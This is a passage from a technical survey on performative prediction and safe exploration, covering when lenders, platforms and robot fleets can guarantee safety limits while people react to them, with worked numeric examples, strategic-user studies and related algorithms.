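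The car simulation avoids this difficulty because the pedestrian reacts within a single encounter and forgets it before the next. Real pedestrians learn across encounters, and those who notice over several months that a company's cars always stop may begin to step out in front of them.

Memory can also make the fallback unsafe, as it did for the lender that retreated from a high approval share. When Cherenson and Panagou's method finds no margins that satisfy the safety condition, it returns to the cautious margins it started with, and the proof assumes that these are still safe. That assumption is reasonable for a team of robots that starts every mission afresh, but not for a car company after pedestrians have spent months getting used to its bolder driving plan.

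## When is no guarantee possible, and what weaker promises remain?

An elementary argument shows that no method can carry a guarantee from one deployment to the next unless it has a bound on how strongly people react, such as κ for the car or τ for the lender. Nobody has a reliable way to derive such a bound for people.

### Two populations with the same records

Suppose the lender permits 5 bad approvals per 100 applicants and has tried every approval share up to 40%. Its measurements are exact, and its applicants react at once and have no memory. At 40%, it finds 3 bad approvals per 100 applicants. These records fit at least two populations. In the steady population, bad approvals rise slowly above 40% and reach 3.1 per 100 at 41%. In the broker population, selling tailored applications becomes worthwhile for brokers at any share above 40%, and bad approvals jump to 9 per 100.

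While the lender stays at or below 40%, it sees the same data in both populations, so any learning method behaves the same way in both. Going above 40% breaks the limit in the broker population, but if the lender never does so, it can't find out that the steady population would have allowed more. Randomizing the decision does not help, because the method then has the same probability of going above 40% in both populations. If the method guarantees the limit with 99% probability in every population, it can go above 40% with probability at most 1%, even in the steady population, where doing so would be harmless.

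More data from the shares already tried would not help either, because both populations would produce the same data at those shares. A bound on the reaction would help. If bad approvals rise by at most 0.2 for each percentage point added to the share, this rules out the broker population, and the lender can go to 50%, because bad approvals would reach at most 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 5. But the bound has to come from somewhere other than the lender's records.

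Without such a bound, the lender can be sure only of the approval shares it has tried and of shares up to 5%, which could not produce more than 5 bad approvals per 100 applicants even if everyone defaulted. If applicants have memory, even the tried shares become uncertain, because two populations can behave alike for a year at 40% and then differ in the thirteenth month.

### A threshold for conformal prediction

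The lender could aim only for reliable predictions once the system has settled. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) study this weaker goal in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*. They assume that an institution retrains until it reaches a performatively stable predictor, and they seek prediction sets that contain the true outcome with probability 1 − α among the people who react to that predictor.

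They measure the reaction by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. A distribution map has sensitivity L if, for every pair of predictors f and g,

TV(D(f), D(g)) ≤ L · d(f, g),

where TV is the total variation distance and d is a chosen distance between predictors. This measure suits conformal prediction because coverage is itself an event. If two populations differ by at most 2 percentage points on every event, coverage differs by at most 2 points. For a lender that predicts a single default rate θ, the total variation distance is just the difference between two default rates, so borrowers who default at a rate of 3% + 0.5θ have L = 0.5.

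The value of L depends on the units of d. Doubling every distance would halve L without changing anything about the borrowers. A threshold at L = 1 is therefore meaningful only on a suitable scale, such as the lender's, where a one-point change in the default rate moves the best prediction by one point.

Mahrous and Di Pietro proved that if L is 1 or more, no method using a finite amount of data can guarantee both of the following in every environment that has this sensitivity and a stable predictor:

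1. At equilibrium, the prediction sets contain the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α.
2. For at least some people, the sets exclude at least one possible outcome.

The second condition is there because the set "repays or defaults" is always right and tells the lender nothing.

The proof again uses two populations that are hard to tell apart. In the rising population, the default rate is 0.01 percentage points above the lender's prediction, up to a ceiling of 99.99%. In the falling population, it is the same amount below the prediction, down to a floor of 0.01%. Both have a sensitivity of 1, since raising the prediction by one percentage point raises the default rate by at most one point. A stable prediction must equal the default rate, which happens only at the ceiling in the rising population and only at the floor in the falling one. Once the system has settled, almost everyone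 in the rising population defaults and almost everyone in the falling population repays, so a set that is right for one population is wrong for the other.

If the lender learns from 1,000 loans and predicts 50% for each, it should expect 500.1 defaults in the rising population and 499.9 in the falling one, while chance typically shifts the count by about 16. Other predictions are hardly more informative. A lender with far more loans could distinguish these two populations, but the proof would then use a smaller gap, proportional to 1/n for n loans. Mahrous and Di Pietro conclude that the remedy is to weaken the feedback, because more data cannot restore the guarantee.

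### The cost below the threshold

If L is below 1, useful coverage at equilibrium becomes possible, but it takes more data than it would if nobody reacted, because feedback magnifies small errors. Suppose the lender cannot tell whether its borrowers default at a rate of 3% + Lθ or 3.1% + Lθ. At L = 0.5, the stable predictions are 6% and 6.2%. At L = 0.9, they are 30% and 31%, so an uncertainty of 0.1 percentage points in the base rate becomes a full percentage point in the prediction.

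In general, an error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − L). To keep the final error the same, the lender must measure more precisely by the same factor. Precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, so the lender needs about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data, which is 4 times as much at L = 0.5, 11 at L = 0.7 and 100 at L = 0.9. Mahrous and Di Pietro proved that in the worst case no informative method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors.

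They also give a method that comes close to this minimum:

1. Retrain repeatedly, each time on new data gathered under the latest predictor.
2. Once the early changes have died down, average the later predictors to reduce noise.
3. Deploy the average, leave it unchanged and collect new data under it.
4. Apply the ordinary conformal rule to the new data.

If the averaged predictor is within a distance e of the stable one, its coverage at equilibrium is at least 1 − α − L · e. With a 90% target, L = 0.5 and e = 0.02, coverage is at least 89%. The proof that the method is efficient assumes that the loss is smooth and strongly convex and that Lβ/γ is below 1, much like the condition for retraining to converge. A variant for a finite set of predictors drops those requirements on the loss but still assumes that any predictor with nearly the lowest loss is close to the best one. It may need 1/(1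 − L)³ times as much data, a factor of 1,000 at L = 0.9.

In simulations with L between 0 and 0.7, the number of samples needed to bring the shortfall in coverage below 2 percentage points was roughly 107/(1 − L)² + 97. By this formula, the lender would need 204 samples if nobody reacted (L = 0) and about 1,290 at L = 0.7. The increase is about sixfold, rather than the elevenfold that 1/(1 − L)² alone would give, because 97 of the samples are needed regardless of the reaction. In a test on credit records with simulated manipulation, the coverage of ranges based on old, unmanipulated records fell well below the 90% target as manipulation increased. The retrained method kept coverage close to 90%, but its ranges were wider.

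Even below the threshold, the guarantee is much weaker than what safe exploration requires. It holds on average across the population and only at equilibrium, so it does not protect people during retraining. It also concerns how often a prediction set is right, not how many borrowers default.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about methods that must work in every environment with a given sensitivity, so an institution that knows more about the reaction may do better. Suppose a hospital's readmission rate under a prediction θ is 90% − 1.5θ for predictions up to 60%, because patients with higher predicted risk get more care. The sensitivity is 1.5, which is above the threshold, and ordinary retraining would make the predictions swing back and forth more and more widely. But if the hospital knows that the reaction follows a straight downward line, it can measure the readmission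 rate at two different predictions and calculate the stable prediction, which is 36%. Feedback in this direction also shrinks errors. If the line actually starts at 91%, the stable prediction is 36.4%, so an error of one point in the starting value changes the stable prediction by 0.4 points.

The equilibrium may also be too far off to matter. In the rising population, each round of retraining raises the prediction by only 0.01 percentage points, so going from 50% to 99.99% would take about 5,000 rounds. Meanwhile, the lender can keep its current predictor, collect new data and get ordinary conformal coverage for the people reacting to that predictor. The theorem does not rule this out, because it applies only to the state where retraining would end.

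Mahrous and Di Pietro point out that excluding outcomes becomes impossible to guarantee when L is 1 or more. This is compatible with Perdomo's result that a learner can always find calibrated predictions, however abruptly people react, because a prediction of 50% can be perfectly calibrated and still exclude neither outcome.

They advise estimating L before full deployment, for example from pilots, and limiting how strongly predictions change decisions if L is too high. They illustrate what determines L using a bank that lends to everyone above a cutoff on a credit score between 0 and 1. Suppose receiving a loan changes a person's chance of repaying by 20 percentage points, and moving the cutoff by 0.01 affects at most 3% of applicants. Then L is at most 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. If twice as many applicants had scores near the cutoff, the bound would be 1.2. However, a pilot can measure these quantities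 only near the cutoffs it tries, and the argument about the steady and broker populations applies to cutoffs farther away.

### Limiting the total violation

No method can guarantee that every round meets the limit unless the reaction is bounded, but it may still be possible to cap the total violation. The lender can try a share of 41%, find 9 bad approvals per 100 applicants and go back to 40%, having broken the limit once, by 4 per 100. This works if one bad round can do only limited harm and if applicants return to their old behaviour once the share is back at 40%.

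Yan and Cao (2023), in *Zero-Regret Performative Prediction Under Inequality Constraints*, developed a method with a guarantee of this kind. They assume that people react in a straight line:

Z = Z₀ + Aθ,

where Z₀ is the data people would produce without any reaction, θ is the policy and A is the unknown strength of the reaction. For example, applicants might report 2,000 dollars more income for every unit by which the lender raises the weight of income in its decisions. The method then works as follows:

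1. Deploy the policy θ = 0 and keep a sample of the data, which shows the population before it reacts.
2. In each round, deploy the current policy and then a randomly altered copy of it. Use the difference between the two sets of data to improve the estimate of A.
3. Shift the original sample by the estimated reaction to work out which change in the policy would reduce the performative risk fastest.
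4. Change the policy in that direction, but charge a price for breaking the constraint. Raise the price whenever the policy breaks the constraint, and lower it whenever the policy has room to spare.

The last step makes this a primal-dual algorithm, which alternately adjusts a policy (the primal variable) and the weight on the penalty for violating the constraint (the dual variable). Yan and Cao proved that over T rounds, both regret and constraint violation grow no faster than the square root of T, up to constant factors. Regret is measured against the performatively optimal policy that meets the constraint, not just a stable one.

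The square root of 10,000 is 100, so over 10,000 rounds with a constant factor of 1, the guarantee permits 100 units of violation in total, an average of 0.01 per round. If a unit is one bad approval per 100 applicants, the lender could exceed its limit by one unit in each of 100 rounds, or by ten units in each of ten rounds. The real constant depends on the problem and may be much larger.

The violations may well come early. The penalty weight on violations starts at zero, so at first the algorithm reduces its loss as if there were no constraint. For a run of 10,000 rounds, the step size is 1/100, so a violation of 2 units raises the weight by only 0.02. If the policy needs a weight of 1 to comply, reaching it takes 50 such rounds, or 100 units of violation, ignoring a small damping term.

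For a lender, the guarantee is weaker in practice than the square root suggests. It bounds the expected total of the policy's deviations from the limit, counting those below it as negative, so cautious rounds cancel harmful ones. It also excludes the randomly altered copies of the policy, which make up half of all deployments after the start and may break the constraint.

Yan and Cao assume that the institution knows the constraint function in advance and that people's reactions do not change it. One of their examples is an investor whose purchases affect future returns but whose limits on risk and trading costs are known formulas. A default rate, by contrast, depends on how applicants behave. In their simulations, the average violation went to zero or below even for a comparison method that ignored the reaction when choosing its policy. The experiments therefore show that estimating the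 reaction improves the objective, but not that it keeps a policy within an unknown constraint.

*Constrained Optimization with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2023) also allows the constraint to change in response to decisions. In its example, a city changes the price of parking, drivers change how long they park, and the constraint includes total parking time. The paper analyses linear constraints and when repeated optimisation converges to a constrained equilibrium. As with plain retraining, prices set before convergence may still break the constraint.

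Another improvement is to limit violations over shorter stretches of time. *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (2025) supplies decision-makers with predictions that keep each one's cumulative violation bounded over every sequence of rounds in a chosen collection. If the collection includes the first month, having few violations later in the year cannot offset having many in that month. But the bound may still be loose when the stretch is short.

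A limit on total violations makes sense when violations add up and somebody can pay for them. A lender with enough reserves to absorb 100 extra bad loans in January may not care much whether they come then or are spread over the year. The limit makes much less sense for a car, because years of careful driving do not compensate a pedestrian injured in the first week. A limit on the total is also risky when people remember earlier policies, because going back to the old policy may not restore the old default rate, and each later round may then add to the total. Wendl and colleagues make the same distinction for safe exploration in general, tolerating poor performance during learning but not lapses in safety.

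### Finding the best policy without a safety limit

Other methods look for the best policy when the population reacts to the policy deployed. Jagadeesan and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, in which a learner has to try options to find out how good they are. Their algorithm reuses the data from each deployment to assess other policies, so it can rule some out without deploying them.

Suppose a traffic app's current policy has a loss of 0.2, and another policy would have had a loss of 0.5 on the same data. If people's reaction can change that figure by at most 0.1, the other policy's true loss is between 0.4 and 0.6, so the app can discard it without deploying it. If the app had only the current policy's loss of 0.2 and had to allow for a change of up to 1.1 between the two policies, the other policy's loss could be anywhere in the possible range of 0 to 1, and the app could not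 rule it out.

The algorithm repeats this in phases. In each phase, it spreads test policies across the region that still looks promising, measures them, discards those that are clearly worse and continues with a finer spread. Its regret depends mainly on how complicated the reaction is, and its final policy is nearly optimal. However, it starts with the whole range of policies, and it may deploy one already shown to be poor if the data would help evaluate nearby policies. Jagadeesan and colleagues consider this a serious limitation, since every deployment affects real people. They call constraints for safe exploration "crucial for performative optimization in practice" and note that the sensitivity their algorithm needs is generally unknown.

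Their calculation could in principle certify safe policies as well as discard bad ones. If harm replaces loss, the interval's upper end has the same form as the condition Performative Risk Control uses to choose its next threshold. They did not build such a method, and it would still require a valid bound on the reaction.

In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) extended the search to sequences of decisions in which both the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states depend on the policy in use. A driverless car, for instance, may change how pedestrians behave at the next crossing. They proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the environment reacts smoothly to the policy and the objective includes a strong enough regulariser, a penalty that keeps the policy from concentrating on a few states and actions.

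The required penalty can be enormous. With S states, discount factor γ, and sensitivities ε_r for the rewards and ε_p for the transitions, its weight must exceed

12 · S^(3/2) · (2ε_r + 5S · ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴.

For ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and sensitivities of only 0.01, the condition requires a penalty strength of nearly 2 million. If each reward is at most 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so with a penalty this strong the reward would have almost no influence on the policy. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so retraining may converge with a much weaker penalty.

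A stable policy can also earn less than other policies. In an example from Mandal and colleagues, choosing action a more often makes action b more rewarding and action a less rewarding. Always choosing action b is stable, but choosing action a one quarter of the time earns more.

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gave the first method that provably finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time. The method makes small random changes to the current policy in opposite directions, deploys both versions and compares how well each does in the environment it creates. From many such comparisons, it estimates which direction improves the result after people react, and moves the policy slightly that way. The proof requires a smooth reaction, regular visits to every state and a regulariser that outweighs the reaction. Each policy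 is evaluated after people have reacted to it. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of evaluations grows with the inverse fourth power of the error, so halving the error takes at least 16 times as many.

Adding a safety limit to this method would not be simple. If the current policy is at the limit, a small change in one direction usually makes it safer and the opposite change makes it unsafe, yet the method needs both changes. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* kept its altered copies of the policy within a limit, but its test used fixed scoring models, which could not react. In a performative environment, the policy also changes the probabilities of moving between states, so its expected cost can change even where its choices stay the same.

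None of these methods guarantees that an unknown safety constraint holds in every round. The methods of Jagadeesan and colleagues, Mandal and colleagues, and Chen and Huang impose no safety constraint. Yan and Cao's method limits only the total violation of a constraint the institution already knows.

### When nobody can model the reaction

Fraudsters and other adversaries may change tactics in ways that no formula anticipates. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, propose a method that needs only samples of what adversaries do under the current decision, not a description of their aims or of how they adapt. Each round, it considers the decisions that would have met the constraint in every sampled case, deploys the one that scores best on the objective, and collects new samples.

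Suppose an online marketplace takes a deposit from each seller to cover refunds if the seller cheats. It wants the smallest deposit that covers the loss in at least 95% of cheating cases. Under a deposit of 500 dollars, the largest loss in 90 cases is 620 dollars, so the marketplace raises the deposit to 620. If sellers kept cheating in the same way, it could be 99% confident that the new deposit met the 95% target, because a deposit that fails in more than 5% of cases has less than a 1% chance of covering 90 independent cases in a row (0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 0.0099). Decisions that set more than one number need more cases.

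But this guarantee applies only to cheats reacting to the old deposit. A larger deposit may lead them to take bigger orders, so that cheating is still profitable. Suppose the largest loss is always 370 dollars plus half the deposit. At a deposit of 620 dollars, losses can reach 680 dollars, and more than 5% of them may exceed the deposit. If the marketplace keeps raising the deposit to match the largest loss, the deposit goes to 680, 710, then 725 dollars, and approaches 740, where the two are equal. Every deposit before that point is smaller than the largest loss it leads to.

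Zhu and Han proved that such a process converges to a self-consistent decision if a change in one decision always leads to a smaller change in the next. In the marketplace, each extra dollar of deposit adds 50 cents to the next one, so the condition holds. If it added a dollar or more, the deposit would never settle. The number of samples per round need only grow logarithmically with the number of rounds. The proof also assumes that the reaction changes gradually and that some decision satisfies the constraint by a margin, however the adversaries react.

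The method therefore doesn't require a model of the adversaries, but it still requires an assumption about how strongly they react. It suits a marketplace that can cover some losses while it catches up. To make every deposit sufficient, the marketplace would again need a margin, and therefore a bound on how strongly the cheats react.

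## What if people react to how the system learns from them?

An online marketplace can learn from how cheating sellers behave as long as they are responding to the current deposit. A cheat might instead keep orders small this month so that the marketplace will lower the deposit next month. That seller is harder to deal with, like the broker who held back during the lender's trial.

### Gaming a decision and steering a learner

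Strategic classification is the standard model of people who respond to today's decision. An institution publishes a rule, and people change the things it measures to get a better result. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2024), in *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, write the choice in the usual economic form. A person with features x presents whichever features x′ maximise

u(x′) − c(x, x′),

where u is the value of the result and c is the cost of the change.

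Suppose a lender approves everyone with a credit score of at least 600. A loan is worth 500 dollars to an applicant, and each extra point on the score costs 10 dollars to obtain but doesn't make the applicant more likely to repay. Applicants will buy up to 50 points, so everyone with a true score of 550 or more gets a loan. A lender that knows these figures can move the cutoff to 650, which only people with a true score of at least 600 will pay to reach. If points actually cost 5 dollars, people with a true score of 550 can still get a loan.

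These applicants care only about the current cutoff. They would behave the same way if the lender never updated it, so data gathered under a cutoff remain a good guide to that cutoff. A strategic user, by contrast, acts partly to influence what the system does later.

Cen and colleagues model such users as players in a repeated game. In each round, the platform makes a recommendation, the user responds, and the platform updates its beliefs about which of several user models fits best. A naive user picks the response with the highest immediate payoff. A strategic user knows how the platform learns, works out which beliefs each pattern of behaviour would eventually produce, and chooses the pattern that maximises long-run payoff minus a penalty for the effort of departing from naive behaviour.

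One of their examples is a film service that sorts viewers into three groups: those who like only horror, only comedy, or everything. Imagine a viewer who enjoys six of its ten horror films and four of its ten comedies. If she clicks on every film she enjoys, the service classifies her as liking everything and recommends from all twenty, of which she enjoys 50%. If she ignores the comedies, it recommends only horror, and she enjoys 60%. She will therefore hide her taste for comedy if the gain of 10 percentage points is worth the effort to her. The service benefits too, because she clicks on more of its recommendations.

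Now suppose the service considers removing toxic films, which would leave two of the horror films she enjoys, four horror films she doesn't, and the four comedies she enjoys. Because its records show no interest in comedy, it forecasts that her click rate will fall from 60% to 33%. In fact she would start clicking only on comedies, and her click rate would rise to 100%. Cen and colleagues proved that a platform can make this kind of mistake even if it perfectly predicts its results under the current algorithm.

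They also proved more generally that, for some users, the forecast can be badly wrong even when the new algorithm is almost identical to the old one and the platform can represent nearly any pattern of behaviour. A tiny change in the algorithm can make a different strategy worthwhile, and the user then switches abruptly. This matters for safe exploration because methods that carry a guarantee from one deployment to the next assume that small policy changes cause small reactions, and strategic users may not react that way. With naive users, the forecast error shrinks as the platform's user models become finer.

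### The music-player experiment

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people behave this way. They built a music player and recruited 750 people online to use it. They analysed 657 of them, after excluding 28 for technical problems, 50 for failing attention checks and 15 for extreme behaviour.

The researchers told a random half of the participants that the player would learn their tastes and recommend new music at the end, and told the other half that the study was about the tastes of the general population. Everyone then listened for five minutes as they would on their usual music service. Before a second five-minute session, the researchers randomly split the participants again, this time into three groups. They told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give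 more weight to listening time, and gave the third no information. In all six combinations, the player drew songs at random from the same pool, so the groups differed only in what they believed about the algorithm.

Participants who believed that likes and dislikes mattered most used them on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who believed that listening time mattered most. The abstract gives the ratio as 1.9, although the ratio of these averages is about 1.8. The group without information averaged roughly three songs fewer than the first group and three more than the second.

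The promise of recommendations also led participants to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skip 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and click the other controls 6.9 more times. They spent less time on each song. These changes fit the idea that they gave up some enjoyable listening to train the algorithm.

Participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, an effect called experimenter demand. Cen and colleagues offer three arguments against this as the main explanation. First, each participant saw only one description of the study's purpose, which didn't mention any particular behaviour, yet the promise of recommendations changed every behaviour the researchers measured. Second, people who heard only about listening time gave fewer likes and dislikes, though their instructions had mentioned neither. Third, the promise affected age groups differently, leading participants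 under 35 to quickly skip 5.6 more songs and older participants 1.3 more.

The argument from the promise of recommendations is the most convincing. The drop in likes is weaker evidence, since participants who were told that listening time matters may have inferred that the researchers cared less about likes. If people adapt to the algorithm to get better recommendations, information about how it works should also matter more to those who expect recommendations, but the researchers found no clear sign of this, which they called surprising. They suggest that participants brought habits from real music services and relied on likes whatever the instructions implied.

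Afterwards, the researchers asked whether participants ever "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them outside the study. About 47% described doing so, 28% did not, and the other answers were unclear. One participant had marked a Blink-182 song they hated as liked to get more punk recommendations. Others reported using private browsing or keeping several accounts. The 47% is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, with a reported standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of strategic behaviour, which may have encouraged people to report it.

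The experiment shows that beliefs about a learning algorithm can change behaviour substantially within minutes. Because it compares group averages, it can't show how many people changed their behaviour. It also can't show how long the effect lasts. Real platforms rarely explain what they measure, so users have to work it out from experience. The stakes in the experiment were also low. Someone trying to get a mortgage has more reason to plan ahead than someone choosing songs, but also has more to lose by acting against their immediate interests.

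### Hidden and exaggerated harm

A safety system that relies on people's feedback can overestimate or underestimate the danger. In the delivery-robot example, n robots cause 2 + 0.1n near misses per 1,000 trips in the long run, and the town allows 10, so up to 80 robots are safe. Suppose the company uses pedestrians' reports to count near misses, and everybody knows the reports determine the size of the fleet.

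Residents who like the deliveries may not report every near miss. If they leave a quarter unreported, a fleet of 100 robots causes 12 near misses per 1,000 trips but produces only 9 reports, and the company certifies that fleet as safe. Residents who dislike the robots may invent near misses. With 3 false reports per 1,000 trips, the reported rate reaches 10 at a fleet of 50, so the company stops expanding there, although 80 robots would be safe.

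More reports would only narrow the company's confidence interval around the reported rate, making the company more confident in the wrong number. If it knew that people hid at most a quarter of near misses and invented none, it could divide the reported rate by 0.75 and certify only fleets with at most 7.5 reports per 1,000 trips. If residents were in fact honest, it would stop at 55 robots.

If the town declared that the fleet would stay at 100 robots, residents would no longer have a reason to hide near misses, and reports could rise from 9 to 12 even if near misses were no more common. A drift detector would then raise a false alarm about the robots.

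Ordinary engagement data are ambiguous for the same reason. Cen and colleagues point out that a new recommendation algorithm may attract more likes because users dislike its suggestions and are working harder to correct them. Platforms sometimes use signals that people seem less likely to control, such as scrolling speed, but Cen and colleagues warn in their theoretical work that users who find out will start to manage their scrolling too. Similarly, the town could replace reports with cameras on the robots, but a determined opponent could step in front of one.

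### When users act together

One person's false report hardly matters in a large data set, but organised groups can have a large effect. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) studies campaigns in which users engage with content they believe an algorithm suppresses. In its survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 had engaged with or avoided content to influence what other people saw.

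The model represents preferences as a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. The platform cannot learn the whole table, so it keeps the strongest patterns and drops the rest. A pattern's strength is its singular value, which measures how much of the table it accounts for. If a minority's tastes form a weak pattern that has nothing in common with the majority's, the platform drops that pattern and recommends popular items that the minority does not want.

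A small example shows how a campaign can change this. Suppose 10,000 readers each give 5 points to one of 100 popular books, with 100 fans per book. Four other readers give 5 points to a niche book and like nothing else. When groups of fans don't overlap, the strength of a book's signal is its rating times the square root of its number of fans, which is 50 for each popular book and 10 for the niche book. If the platform drops every signal with a strength of 20 or less, it recommends popular books to the four readers.

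Now one fan of each popular book, 100 people in all, also gives the niche book 3 points. The squares of its ratings add up to 4 × 25 + 100 × 9 = 1,000. Fedorova and colleagues' formula subtracts an allowance for the overlap with the supporters' own favourites, which is 150 here. The niche book's strength is therefore at least √850, or about 29, so the platform keeps the book. The supporters still get their favourites, which they rated 5. The four readers, who are outside the campaign, now get the book they want because 1% of readers coordinated their ratings.

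The campaign must know how much the platform ignores, how strong the majority's and minority's patterns are, and how the supporters' tastes overlap to choose the right rating. Fedorova and colleagues proved that small errors in these figures do no harm. They also simulated a cruder campaign by training a language model to recommend young-adult books from Goodreads records, then altering the records of 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books. To each of these records they added one of ten niche books, along with older books by the targeted authors. Recommendations for the niche readers improved and overall accuracy hardly changed, but a campaign of that size would be hard to organise.

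The platform can gain from the protest. Four more readers receive suitable books, and the campaign adds 300 points to total engagement, so a platform that uses either measure to judge its success has little reason to discourage the protest.

Coordination is more troubling for a safety system. Fedorova and colleagues note that their approach could also describe bots or organised negative reviews, and a group could use the same power to hide complaints or fabricate them. Random errors in separate reports tend to cancel out as reports accumulate, but errors shared by people following the same instructions do not. A sensitivity estimate based on individuals acting separately would also miss the jump when a campaign begins.

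### Committing to a rule

An institution can try to make behaviour more predictable by announcing its rule and keeping to it. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and chooses the best response. The lender with the 650 cutoff is a leader. It chose its cutoff by working out how applicants would respond, which required knowing the value of a loan and the price of a better score.

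*Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (Balcan, Fragkia and Harris, 2026) studies a leader that meets a series of followers of different types. For example, a lender might face some honest applicants and some who use brokers. The lender knows how each type responds to every possible rule but finds out an applicant's type only after committing to a rule, so it has to predict the type from other information, such as the time of year. If an adversary can choose both the information and the types without restriction, the leader's regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, in which case it never learns to do well.

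Balcan and colleagues proved that learning becomes possible if the relationship between the information and the type is simple enough. The leader doesn't always have to identify types accurately, because confusing two of them matters only when it leads to a bad choice. But the leader does need to know how each type would respond, which is usually the hardest thing to find out.

Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play Sequential Games versus Unknown Opponents*, drop that requirement. Their method, StackelUCB, estimates the opponent's response from experience, using confidence intervals much like SafeOpt's. It assumes that the response varies smoothly with the leader's action and the opponent's type, that the response's complexity has a known bound, and that the leader learns the opponent's type after every round. Under common smoothness assumptions, regret then grows more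 slowly than the number of rounds. In simulated traffic routing and wildlife protection, StackelUCB did better than the alternatives the researchers tried.

StackelUCB does not guarantee safety. It values each action by the most favourable response within the confidence interval, so it tends to try uncertain actions. A safe method would have to plan for the least favourable response.

In both models, the follower responds only to the leader's current action, so neither covers a borrower who repays a small loan to get a large one next year. To account for that borrower, the lender would have to commit to its entire learning rule and treat the rule as its action. Each trial of a rule could then take years, and the lender would need several trials to find out how people respond to different rules.

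### Making honest feedback worthwhile

Cen and colleagues recommend removing users' reason to act strategically. They call a platform trustworthy if users gain nothing in the long run by departing from naive behaviour and receive at least a chosen minimum payoff when they behave naively. The minimum is needed because a service that recommends only videos everyone hates also gives users no reason to act strategically.

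They propose offering several algorithms and better ways to give feedback. With separate horror and comedy feeds, the film viewer could click on comedies without filling her horror feed with them. A button for "I liked this, but don't show me more" would let her separate her opinion of one film from what she wants to see in the future.

A more detailed user model can also help, but not always. If the platform could represent her exact taste, honest clicks would bring her only films she enjoys. But Cen and colleagues proved that adding a user model can lower the platform's payoff. The added model may fit the viewer's pretended taste better than the old ones do, yet lead to recommendations she dislikes. She then has to pretend to have a different taste, which may be worse for the platform.

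To use this remedy, the designer must know what users want from the system later and why honest behaviour fails to get it. Users' interests don't have to match the platform's exactly, but there are some conflicts a feedback button can't resolve. A borrower who plans to default on a large loan gains by looking reliable now, and a resident who wants no robots gains by inventing near misses as long as the reports determine the fleet's size.

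### Calibrating against manipulation

Another approach is to assume that people will manipulate their data and to make the predictions cautious enough to allow for it. Csillag and colleagues do this with a version of conformal prediction that replaces each past error with the largest error the person could have caused by any manipulation on a list the designer supplies.

In the earlier example of nine past loans, the eighth-smallest error set an 80% range of plus or minus 120 dollars. Suppose the lender recalculates each error using the most misleading form that loan's borrower could have submitted, and the eighth-smallest error is now 190 dollars. A range of plus or minus 190 dollars then has at least an 80% probability of containing the next borrower's repayment, whichever manipulation on the list that borrower uses.

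The designer must therefore know which manipulations are possible. The designer can work these out from assumptions about what people want and how hard it is for them to change, or from a simulation of the population. The assumptions can range from no manipulation to fully rational choice. For the simulation, Csillag and colleagues suggest using language models to simulate the individuals.

If people do something that is not on the list, coverage falls by at most the average total variation distance between their behaviour and the closest listed manipulation. With a distance of 0.15, the lender is still guaranteed at least 65% coverage. But if the listed manipulation is adding exactly 2,000 dollars to income and applicants add 2,100 instead, the distance is 1 and the bound is useless. Csillag and colleagues therefore advise including some randomness in the listed manipulations.

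Their guarantee also assumes that manipulation changes people's features but not their true outcomes, as in the credit simulation by Li and colleagues. This assumption fits an applicant who tailors a form, but not a borrower who repays on time to influence the lender, because repayment is itself the outcome. The guarantee also doesn't cover people whose actual preferences change.

### Protecting the people on whom the system explores

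People have good reason to avoid or mislead a system that experiments at their expense. *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2020) requires that each person's expected reward, given everything the system knows at that moment, be at least as high as that of a known safe option. A benefit to later users cannot make up for a loss to an earlier one.

The system may still explore by mixing promising options with doubtful ones. Imagine an app that recommends restaurants and uses a familiar chain, with a value of 0, as its safe option. It expects a bistro to be worth 2 and a food stall to be worth −1, though the stall might turn out to be excellent. If it sends a diner to the bistro with probability 1/3 and to the stall with probability 2/3, the expected value is

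1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × (−1) = 0,

so the diner does as well on average as at the chain.

The order of exploration matters. If the app tried the bistro alone and found it worse than the chain, it would have nothing to balance the stall's negative expectation and could never try the stall. Bahar and colleagues proved that pairing any promising option with the best of the doubtful ones is optimal over a long enough time, if the doubtful options have a clear ranking. Once the app finds a place that is better than the chain, it can use that place to balance trials of all the others.

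Some earlier methods get people to explore by withholding information about how previous users fared. This lets the system steer people towards options they would otherwise avoid. Bahar and colleagues call this manipulation and want to avoid it, partly because it could damage long-term relationships with users.

However, their own guarantee applies before the random draw. Two-thirds of the diners in the example go to a place the app expects to be worse than the chain. Diners who knew the app's estimates would have a reason to agree to the draw and then ignore an unfavourable result. The designer must therefore know whether people will follow their recommendations, as well as how likely each option is to please them. The model also assumes that each option has a fixed value, which the app learns exactly from one visit. A diner who exaggerates a bad meal to influence later recommendations would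 give the app a false value, which it would then use to decide what is safe for everyone else.

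## What if the system changes the people whose behaviour measures its safety?

Strategic users change what they do to influence a system, but they still want the same things. The film viewer who hides her taste for comedy, for example, still likes comedy. But what a system shows people can also change their tastes, opinions and habits. If the system then uses their clicks or approval as evidence that it is safe, it relies on the judgement of people it has helped to change.

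### A recommender that shows nothing harmful

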